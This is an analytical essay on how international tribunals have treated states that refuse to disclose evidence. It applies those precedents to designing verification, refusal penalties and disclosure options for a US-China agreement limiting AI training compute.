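The closest judicial counterpart to a menu of disclosure options comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). In the case against Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, prosecutors wanted documents from Croatia. They believed some would prove Croatia's part in Bosnian Croat operations in 1992 and 1993, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Subpoena Appeal Hearing* (1997). Croatia refused on grounds of sovereignty and national security, citing the Corfu Channel judgment.

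The tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected the comparison in October 1997. The International Court of Justice had asked for the British orders under a rule that imposed no firm duty, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal's statute required states to comply with its orders. States could not keep back evidence by claiming national security, but the chamber suggested several ways to protect legitimate secrets:

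1. A single judge reads the documents.
2. The state provides certified translations, so the tribunal's translators never see the documents.
3. The judge hears the state in a closed session, without the other side and without a transcript.
4. The judge returns documents that are irrelevant, or whose relevance matters less than the security concern. The state may black out parts of the rest if a senior official signs a statement explaining why.
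5. In exceptional cases, a state acting in good faith may withhold one or two documents of little relevance. The responsible minister must sign a statement that he has personally examined them, summarize their contents, and explain why they matter little and why the state wants to withhold them.

The minister's statement is the weakest option, because a government with something to hide could sign a false one. The chamber therefore attached conditions to it. The judge may consider the state's record of cooperation and demand more detail or a closed hearing. In practice, the state has to justify its secrecy but does not have to disprove the charge against the accused.

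If the judge is still not satisfied, the tribunal can find that the state has broken its duty and report it to the UN Security Council. The chamber said nothing about inferring what the missing documents contain. Caution made sense because Blaškić was on trial, he was not responsible for Croatia's silence, and the documents might have helped him. A finding of breach was also a limited threat, because the tribunal had no power to enforce its orders against states, as IWPR's *The Appeals Chamber 'Subpoena Decision'* (1997) pointed out.

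*International Criminal Tribunals and State Sources of Proof* (2004) suggests that the ruling may conflict with the more protective Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Article 72 of that treaty lists summaries, redactions and closed hearings among the ways to resolve a dispute over secret evidence. Under the same article, if a state still refuses to provide evidence that the judges consider necessary, the judges may infer that a fact did or did not exist, and this inference can favor the accused. They may also report the state if its refusal breaks its obligations.

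### Rejecting protections that a state asked for

A trade dispute comes closer to testing the argument for menus, because the state that withheld the evidence was also the accused. When Brazil challenged Canada's aircraft subsidies at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the panel asked for the terms on which a Canadian state lender had financed a sale to ASA, an American airline. The loan could be a prohibited subsidy only if its terms gave the borrower a benefit.

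Canada proposed special procedures to protect business secrets, and the panel adopted them with one change that Brazil requested. Canada then refused to supply the loan terms, partly because it considered the procedures inadequate. It also argued that it did not have to answer until Brazil had made a preliminary case.

In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected both of Canada's excuses. It held that states have a duty to answer a panel's requests, and that Canada could not ask for special procedures and then decide for itself that they were not good enough. It found Canada's position "curious" because Canada had asked for the same procedures on appeal.

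The Appellate Body kept the three effects of refusal apart. Canada had broken its duty to answer. A panel could draw an adverse inference from that, but only as a reasonable conclusion from the facts and not as a punishment. Nor did an inference change who had to prove the case. The facts in favor of one were strong:

- There was no reason to doubt that the loan terms existed and were relevant.
- Canada had not denied having them.
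- They were not public.
- Canada's excuses had failed.

The Appellate Body wrote that it "might well have concluded" that the missing information was damaging to Canada. But it let the panel's contrary decision stand, ruling only that the panel had not abused its discretion. The panel had found too little basis for an inference because Brazil had not tried to show that the loan was cheaper than a commercial one. The Appellate Body left Brazil free to bring a new complaint.

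Of the rulings discussed here, this one best supports the menu argument, because the confidentiality procedures helped defeat Canada's excuse. But the Appellate Body never decided whether those procedures would have protected the information. It held Canada to the procedures because Canada had not appealed the panel's decision to adopt them. Carnegie and Carson think Canada was withholding information that could have helped clear it. If they are right about the loan, the inference the Appellate Body was tempted to draw would have been wrong.

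### Records that one court saw and another did not

In 2007 the International Court of Justice faced a similar request in a case where Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide during the war of 1992 to 1995. Citing military secrecy, Serbia had blacked out parts of the records of Yugoslavia's Supreme Defence Council, a senior decision-making body. Bosnia asked for complete copies and argued that Serbia's refusal should shift the burden of proof, especially on whether Serbia was responsible for the acts of Bosnian Serb forces.

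The International Court of Justice (2007) did not order Serbia to produce the complete records, noting that Bosnia already had extensive evidence from the Yugoslavia tribunal. It started from the rule that a party must prove what it asserts, and did not shift the burden of proof to Serbia. Bosnia suggested that the court could draw its own conclusions from the blacked-out passages, and the court wrote only that it had "not failed to note" the suggestion. It held that genocide had taken place at Srebrenica and that Serbia had failed to prevent it, but did not find that Serbia had committed it.

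The full records were already in The Hague, where both courts sat. Serbia had given them to the Yugoslavia tribunal for the trial of its former president, Slobodan Milošević, on condition that most stayed sealed. *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* (IWPR, 2007) reports that a Serbian official had said two years earlier that a major concern was how the records might affect Bosnia's case if they became public. Because Serbia had already let one court's judges read them, national security is a less convincing explanation for withholding them from the other court. The official's remark suggests that Serbia feared losing, although a compliant state may fear this too, as Britain's case shows.

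The episode also shows a danger of confidential options. Serbia gave evidence to one court under seal, and the seal kept it from another court. A state could similarly satisfy an international inspectorate while a rival government, or a court hearing a related dispute, receives nothing.

The judgment is limited evidence of how courts treat a refusal, because the International Court of Justice never ordered Serbia to produce the unedited documents, so Serbia never defied an order. In dissent, the Court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, argued that the judges should have required the documents and drawn inferences more freely if Serbia withheld them. The argument for menus also depends on a specific request coming first, since only rejecting such a request counts as a refusal.

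### Rules for arbitration

Private arbitrators, who settle commercial disputes and many claims by investors against governments, often follow the International Bar Association's Rules on the Taking of Evidence. Article 9 of the 2020 version covers both secrecy and refusal. Arbitrators may exclude a document for compelling reasons of commercial confidentiality or political sensitivity, including official secrecy, or admit it under suitable confidentiality protection. Under Article 3, they may also have an independent expert, bound to secrecy, read a disputed document and report on the objection.

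Arbitrators may infer that a document would be adverse to a party if the party fails "without satisfactory explanation" to produce it when ordered. They may also count bad faith against the party when they divide the costs. Article 9 does not expressly connect the power to infer with the power to protect confidentiality, but the requirement of a satisfactory explanation connects them in practice. A party that has turned down a suitable confidentiality arrangement can no longer cite confidentiality as its explanation. If the arbitrators accept the secrecy objection and exclude the document, the party has not disobeyed an order, so there is no basis for this inference.

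The rule also limits arbitrators to inferring that the missing document is unfavorable, not that the party is liable. If a state refuses to supply signed totals of what its chips did, a tribunal could similarly infer that the totals differ from the state's declaration. The tribunal would need other evidence to conclude that any excess went to a forbidden training run.

### Whether the protected option adds weight

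| | Protected way to answer | Refusal as a breach | Refusal as evidence | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corfu Channel (British orders) | Showing the orders to the Court alone | No finding of breach | No inference | Not shifted |
| Blaškić | Five protections, from a single judge to a minister's statement | Yes, with a report to the Security Council | Not addressed | State must justify its secrecy |
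| Canada – Aircraft | Procedures for business secrets | Yes | Allowed, but the panel declined | Not shifted |
| Bosnia v. Serbia | None offered by the Court | No order to disobey | None stated | Bosnia's request not granted |
| International Bar Association rules | Confidentiality arrangements or an independent expert | Possible effect on costs | Allowed | Not shifted |

The judges in the four cases never found against a state because it had declined a protected disclosure option. They established that a court or tribunal may reject secrecy as an excuse when such an option exists, and may sometimes draw a conclusion from the refusal. They did not say that a refusal counts for more when the option exists, or how much more.

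Some older practice supports the reasoning behind menus. A commission on claims between Mexico and the United States, cited by the WTO's Appellate Body, held that it could take account of an unexplained failure to produce important evidence. If the reasoning is right, such a failure should count for more when the evidence could have been disclosed confidentially, but no court in these cases tested this by comparing refusals made with and without a confidential option.

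Corfu Channel is better evidence of how states behave than of how judges do. The archives confirm that Britain refused a confidential option because it feared what the orders would show. But one government's files can't establish how often compliant states do the same.

### Objections to drawing the inference

States have little ground to claim the right against self-incrimination, which belongs to people facing punishment. The Appeals Chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) reasoned that, because the tribunal's statute expressly protected accused individuals from having to testify against themselves, its drafters would have written an exception for states if they had wanted one. A state that has agreed to inspections has even less ground for complaint, although its officials or engineers may still need protection if the evidence could send them to prison. The economic case for a right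 to silence, described earlier, supports limiting the penalty for a refusal but doesn't justify ignoring it.

Unequal treatment of states is a more serious problem. In the Corfu Channel judgment, the court held silence against Albania, which had a new and weak government, but did not hold open refusal against Britain, a great power. The difference is partly defensible, because physical evidence supported the inference about Albania and the British squadron's conduct pointed away from one about Britain. Even so, powerful states usually have more secrets to cite and less to fear from a finding of breach. A rule that treats every refusal of the same option alike would reduce this advantage.

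A powerful accuser also may not collect the evidence itself. In November 1946, Britain swept the Corfu Channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice unanimously found that this violated Albanian sovereignty. It warned that a right to intervene for evidence would in practice belong to the strongest states.

Confidential procedures can create a different inequality, because a party excluded from a closed hearing cannot challenge what the judge reads there. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, since the excluded party could check the proof directly.

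The most serious danger is that a tribunal will find a violation from a refusal alone. The usual reply is that a refusal can corroborate other evidence but not replace it. Suppose that a tribunal must be 95% sure before it finds a violation. (Courts rarely state a figure, but the International Court of Justice requires fully conclusive evidence for the gravest charges.) In the earlier example, refusing a good menu raised the probability of violation from 10% to 77%, which is below that threshold. If evidence from chip sales and a whistleblower had already raised the probability to 60%, the same refusal would raise it to about 98%. Without the menu, a refusal would be only three times as likely from a violator as from a compliant state, and would raise the probability from 60% to only 82%.

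The reply works only if no single innocent explanation could account for both the refusal and the other evidence. A secret but lawful military program could explain a site's large chip purchases, its constant power use and its government's refusal to let anyone look. If 30% of compliant states with such a site would refuse every option on the menu, rather than 3%, the probability of a violation falls back from 98% to 82%. A tribunal that counted each fact as separate evidence would overlook the shared explanation and convict.

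## Writing a menu into an AI compute agreement

International courts have rules about refusal but seldom a fixed list of ways to answer. Proposals for AI agreements tend to include many ways to check compliance but no rule about what a refusal shows. One example is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

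### What the existing proposals provide

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the limit used in the earlier examples. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. To get it, a government would have to supply the training code and give staff of a new international technical body supervised access to all the training data. The staff could read the data at the site or through a secure system, but could not take it away. If the government didn't give them enough access, the body could reject the run. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site would also have to approve the run in writing.

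For chips already in use, the technical body would choose from an open list of methods that includes inspectors, cameras, power measurements, devices on the chips and rerunning declared work. Sites that matter to national security could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. If no method gave enough assurance, the state would have to switch the chips off.

These rules work like a license. A state that won't open its data may not train, and nobody has to decide whether it meant to cheat. This makes it largely unnecessary to infer anything from a refusal when the concern is future runs, but the rules don't help with a run that may already have taken place.

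The draft provides challenge inspections for suspected past or hidden violations. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 inspections a year. But the agreement's Executive Council would have to approve each one by consensus, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own territory, because nothing in the article makes an accused member step aside. A version of the article on the website If Anyone Builds It requires only a majority, but on a two-member council that still means both members.

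The draft sets no specific penalty for refusing an approved inspection. The accuser could use the dispute procedure, which requires the host to acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Council then found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. The draft's one presumption is that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is aiming at superintelligence. This settles the motive only after someone has established that a violation occurred.

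In the Safe AI Forum's November 2026 paper on US-China verification, Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn broad policy goals into concrete claims that a government might want to check. They divide the ways of checking these claims into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspections seem to belong to the first group, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and network taps or special chips to the third. Shih and colleagues call the three approaches complementary, which suggests using them together. But a menu needs at least two options that are each good enough to settle the same claim alone.

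*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other did. The study recommends a new inspectorate for AI that would monitor computing continuously and send people to investigate anomalies. Its figures don't measure how well the treaties worked, so they are better evidence of what states will sign than of what catches violators.

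No published proposal appears to both give the inspected state a menu of answers and specify what follows if it rejects them all. The draft treaty has a list, but the technical body chooses from it. Baker and colleagues describe a presumption that a failure to cooperate indicates a violation, but it doesn't depend on what the state was offered. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, ends its analysis at the detection of a violation and leaves the response open.

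### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are not negotiating anything this detailed in public. Their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). The dialogue they planned for November was to cover testing methods as well as the incident channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

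Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on November 19 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December. The same week, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). None of these commitments limits training or opens a data center to the other side.

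There is some interest in the tools. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on technology for pacing AI development. In China, Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* points out that the cryptography for privacy-preserving proofs already exists. A menu would let each government rely on the kind of check it prefers, but the governments would first have to agree on a limit worth checking.

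### Starting the procedure

The first clause has to settle what triggers a request. If a government must accuse another to make one, politics may stop it from doing so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states historically don't request challenge inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. No government is publicly known to have requested one against any state under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so patronage can't be the whole explanation. They propose that unusual computing activity start the procedure automatically. This would help with several of the possible causes, because no government would have to accuse another or expose its intelligence sources.

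An automatic trigger needs a numerical threshold. The parties could convert each declared cluster's power readings into an estimate of the computation performed, subtract whatever routine checks had explained, and start the procedure when the remainder reached a quarter of the training limit. The remainder should accumulate over the year so that a violator couldn't avoid the trigger by splitting a run into five bursts, each just under a quarter of the limit.

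Innocent surges will also set off the trigger. If a country has 500 declared clusters and each has a 1% chance of an innocent surge in any month, it will face about 60 alarms a year, three times the draft treaty's cap on challenge inspections. The first response to an alarm should therefore take little effort, such as a request for an explanation. Another simple step is to compare the declared use of the chips with the owner's line of business. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes this check as relatively established and not invasive.

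If the explanation isn't good enough, the inspectorate should write down the exact claim in dispute before anyone chooses an option, because each option can settle some claims and not others:

| Claim in dispute | Options that could settle it | An option that could not |
|---|---|---|
| The extra work at this cluster was inference on declared models | Recomputation, or full access to equipment and records | A video tour |
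| This building holds only the chips on its register | Managed access, or a video tour that the inspector directs | A zero-knowledge proof about recorded work |
| These chips were off last month | Readings from a sealed power meter | A visit today |
| The country has no other large cluster | None | Any check of a declared site |

A narrow claim protects more secrets but covers fewer possible violations. Whichever claim the inspectorate writes down, a pass should close it, and the verifier should need new facts to open another. Otherwise, a state that answers one question could face a broader one the next day.

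### Deciding what goes on the menu

One weak option can attract every violator, so the parties should jointly test each option before listing it. Suppose they require that a violator pass less than 20% of the time. If testers make 14 independent attempts to cheat and the option catches all of them, the parties can be 95% confident that it meets the standard, because an option that missed 20% of attempts would catch 14 in a row only about 4% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 2%, the parties would need 149 honest trials without a false alarm.

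The harder problem is that a government whose engineers discover during testing how to fool a device may keep quiet and use the attack once the device is on the menu. It will report the flaw if it mainly fears its rival's cheating, but not if it wants to cheat itself, so passing a joint test is weaker evidence of a device's security than it appears. Testers from third countries and rewards for reporting flaws would reduce the problem but not remove it.

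Few of the technical options could pass such a test today. On-site inspection is ready now, although *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that it takes a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic, finding that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. An agreement signed soon might therefore start with full and managed access and add recomputation once it passed the test. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests that governments could first try new methods when enforcing export controls. Those trials would improve the tools but couldn't replace a joint test, because the exporting country would run them alone.

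The next choice is who picks from the list. The host knows which secrets a site contains, so it can best avoid an option that would expose them. But if the host can pick freely after a dispute begins, it can pick whichever check it has most recently learned to beat. As a compromise, each site's annual declaration could list two acceptable options, and the host could choose between them when a concern arises. If it doesn't choose in time, the inspectorate would choose from the same two.

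All listed options should have equal status, and the inspectorate should report only whether the host has resolved the concern. The draft treaty would make this difficult because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered, even though another paragraph limits inspectors to passing on information relevant to the agreement. Each government would see which option its rival had chosen and anything sensitive that the check revealed to the body. A compliant state would then have nearly as much reason to fear the inspectorate as to fear its rival. A menu would need to exempt the material that its private options protect from this sharing requirement.

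### Keeping evidence while the clock runs

A deadline can't be short enough to stop a run at a very large site. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips could perform the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, well before its 24-hour deadline for access. A deadline can still prevent stalling and establish when silence becomes a refusal. The Iran deal's 24-day clock did this but would be slow for a computing dispute. The draft's five days for an explanation, followed by a few days to choose an option, would give most governments time to consult the agencies and companies involved.

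The duty to preserve records must apply before any dispute, because short deadlines don't help if the operator has already deleted the evidence. The strongest protection is network taps that give the verifier hashes of the records in advance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record these hashes at the link between a data center and the outside world. The operator would be in breach if it failed to produce records that match the hashes.

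The parties must also decide how long operators keep the full records. Keeping them for six months would cover most disputes but would also create a large store of customer data that someone could steal. A shorter period would protect privacy but let a violator stall the verifier until the records were deleted.

Until the deadline, the agreement could cap the cluster at its normal power. The host could keep serving customers, but a forbidden run would slow down or stop. The cap would not prevent people from carrying files out. During the 24 hours before a challenge inspection, the draft treaty would let officials inspect any person or vehicle leaving the site, which goes further than the Chemical Weapons Convention does.

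Some hosts will be unable to use either of the options they declared, perhaps because a fire destroyed the records. They should have to say so before the deadline for choosing and explain why to a small panel of experts sworn to secrecy. The panel could offer a substitute, such as interviews with engineers in place of missing logs. If no substitute works, the material consequences should match those of a refusal, because lighter consequences would attract violators. The official record should still describe the host as unable rather than unwilling, since the difference matters to anyone who later uses the case as evidence.

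### What follows a refusal

The draft treaty's rule that a state must switch off hardware it can't account for is a good first consequence, because it prevents further harm without a finding of guilt. A shutdown would hurt a compliant state with paying customers more than a violator that had already finished its training run. This difference helps the menu separate the two, even if it seems perverse. The compliant state has more reason to answer, and the violator still has little reason to risk a check.

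A shutdown alone would deter poorly for the same reason, so the second step could be a suspension of chip imports. The two penalties need to be set together because their combined loss matters. In the earlier illustration with managed access, the total loss from refusing had to be between 5.2 and 8 months of imports. If the shutdown hurts a compliant state as much as two months without imports, a four-month suspension brings its total loss to six months. The agreement should fix these figures in advance and reserve heavier penalties for a proven violation.

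The agreement should also state what a refusal can prove. It could leave the question to whoever decides the dispute, allow an inference, or presume a violation unless the state disproves it. A clause that allows an inference, but guards against finding a violation from the refusal alone, might read:

> If a party declines every listed option it is able to use, the inspectorate shall record a refusal. A refusal is a breach of this agreement. A tribunal may treat a refusal as evidence that the party exceeded the training limit, but only together with other evidence that the party's reason for refusing would not explain.

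The last condition covers cases like the secret but lawful military program.

### A power surge, day by day

Suppose a host government has declared a cluster of 20,000 chips for inference only. The chips can perform about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day and normally run at half that capacity. One week, their power readings jump to a level that implies 90% of capacity. The unexplained work is about 2.8 × 10²³ operations a day, which adds up to a quarter of a 10²⁵-operation limit after nine days. Day 0 is the day the trigger goes off.

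| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspectorate automatically notifies the host, which must cap the cluster at its normal power. |
| 1 | The host acknowledges the notice. |
| 5 | The host attributes the surge to a new customer, but the bills it is willing to show cover only half of the extra work. |
| 6 | The inspectorate writes down the claim in dispute: all the work during the surge was inference on declared models. The rival government asks for full access. |
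| 7 | The host rejects full access. |
| 8 | The host chooses recomputation, one of the two options it declared for this site. |
| 9 | The inspectorate picks 1,000 hashes at random from the nine days of the surge. |
| 10–16 | The sealed facility inside the data center reruns the matching records. |
| 17 | All but one of the records match. The inspectorate reports that the host has resolved the concern, and the host lifts the cap. |

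The rejection on day 7 is not a refusal, and the host doesn't have to reveal that its new customer is an intelligence agency. The rival may suspect this but learns nothing about the agency's work.

The host doesn't fail over a single mismatch, because the parties adopted the two-mismatch threshold suggested earlier. A hidden training run would probably cause far more mismatches. If a tenth of the extra work had been training, that would be about 4% of all the work during the surge, or roughly 44 of the 1,000 records. A violator would have a better chance of hiding training by attacking the network taps than by relying on the sample to miss it.

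The power cap also matters. If the surge had continued until day 17, the unexplained work would have reached 72% of the limit, and under a 24-day clock it would have reached 91%.

Suppose the rival thought on day 0 that there was a 20% chance of a forbidden run. Suppose also that violators and compliant states are equally likely to choose recomputation, that violators pass 10% of the time, and that the false alarm rate is 1%. A pass then reduces the probability to about 2.5%. The rival can reasonably drop the matter at this cluster, though not its suspicions about other sites.

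In the other branch, the host rejects full access on day 7 and lets day 8 pass without choosing. The inspectorate picks recomputation for it and sets a deadline of day 10. The host neither supplies the records nor claims that it can't. On day 10 the inspectorate records a refusal, and the host must switch the cluster off. Because the host has let nobody in, the verifier has to confirm the shutdown from the power line or from heat visible to satellites. If the host keeps the chips running, it commits a second breach that is much easier to prove than the first.

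The import suspension starts on day 30. The host can end it early by accepting recomputation, because the hashes make records supplied late almost as reliable as records supplied on time. An offer to admit inspectors on day 60 would be worth less, since the host would have had two months to clear the building.

How much the refusal should raise the rival's suspicion depends on the site. Suppose 60% of violators would refuse, while the rest would risk a check, and only 4% of compliant states would refuse. The probability of a violation then rises from 20% to 79%. These assumptions would be reasonable if the site had passed recomputation every quarter for the past two years. If the host had moved a military program into the building last month, perhaps 20% of compliant states would refuse, and the probability would rise only to 43%. In both cases the host has broken the agreement and faces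 the same shutdown and suspension, so the inspectorate doesn't have to decide which figure is right.

### Sites that nobody declared

The design works best at clusters that already have meters and taps, but these are the sites that need it least. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centers with as few as 10,000 advanced chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that its own figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis, which doesn't establish the smallest detectable site.

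The training limit determines how much this matters. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden chips would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁵ operations, but only about a month to perform 10²⁴. A stricter limit therefore makes an agreement depend more on intelligence and whistleblowers and less on its menu.

If a government suspects that an undeclared building holds AI chips, most of the menu is useless because nobody recorded what the chips did. Inspectors could still establish whether the chips are there. Managed access might suit this task, since the host could cover everything except power lines, cooling equipment and the outlines of racks. But a compliant state is most likely to have lawful secrets in a secret building, so a refusal there should be treated as weaker evidence of a violation than a refusal at a commercial cluster. The agreement should require inspectors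 to record the two kinds of refusal separately.

### Options that stop working

An option that passes its tests this year may fail them next year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical convention's inspection rules have largely held up since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. A listing should therefore expire after about a year unless the option passes new tests.

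If a flaw appears in an option between tests, either party should be able to demonstrate it to the technical body and have the option suspended at once. The draft treaty offers a useful model, since its director-general can make urgent changes to some limits for 30 days, after which the Council must approve them. Without the requirement to demonstrate a flaw, a government could suspend the one option that protects its rival's secrets and then demand full access.

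If a broken option is suspended and it was the only one a host could accept at a site, the host may refuse the others for innocent reasons. The agreement could allow 60 days to install a replacement, with the cluster under a power cap, before rejecting the remaining options counts as a refusal. The inspectorate should also recheck recent passes under the broken option while operators still have the records.

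### States that can ignore a penalty

Penalties are weakest against the two countries that matter most, because under the draft treaty either could veto an inspection and probably a finding against itself. A menu would need at least the recording of a refusal and the requirement to shut down to be automatic, so that neither country could block them. Great powers may not sign such a clause. Without it, the menu could still produce information about their conduct, but the agreement couldn't be relied on to punish them.

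Even an automatic suspension of chip imports would affect the two countries very differently, because the United States doesn't depend on China for its most advanced chips. China's dependence on American chips may be shrinking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy, as China tried to build its own supply, according to AsiaOne. A penalty high enough to make a compliant state answer when the parties signed could be too low a few years later.

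Reciprocity may be more reliable. If one country refuses a check on a 20,000-chip cluster, the other could withdraw a cluster of the same size from monitoring until the first complies. No court or council has to enforce this. But a few such exchanges could leave the agreement with little to monitor. In a stronger version, which Scher and colleagues suggest as a barrier to withdrawal, switches in both countries' clusters would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, though few militaries would accept that.

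As a last resort, the draft lets any party take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, on credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence or imminently intends to. The text doesn't specify whether a refusal counts as credible evidence. A menu should state that a refusal alone does not. Even at a 79% probability of violation, roughly one refusal in five would come from a compliant state, and a strike, unlike the suspension of an import license, can't be reversed.

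### Requests made in bad faith

A verifier can abuse the procedure to spy, to disrupt a competitor or to collect refusals for propaganda. Under the draft's approval rule for medium-sized training runs, for example, American and Chinese inspectors may each withhold approval without having to give a reason, so either government could delay its rival's permitted research indefinitely.

Repeated requests can also produce a false finding by chance. If a check has a 2% false alarm rate and a hostile government uses all 20 requests the draft allows each year, a compliant state has a 33% chance of failing at least once. Requiring a second, independent check before any finding would reduce that chance to under 1%.

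The agreement could also penalize careless requests. Each government might start the year with ten requests, separate from the automatic triggers. It would lose a request if the host passed, but get it back if the host failed or refused. This would discourage governments from using requests to look for secrets, but it would also discourage a government with a real but uncertain suspicion, so the allowance shouldn't be too small.

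A host could also act in bad faith by rejecting one inspector after another until the deadline passed, since the draft lets both the accuser and the host approve the members of an inspection team. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but these help only if the host can't remove names once a request has arrived. The inspectorate should record a host that rejects everyone on its own list as having declined the inspection.
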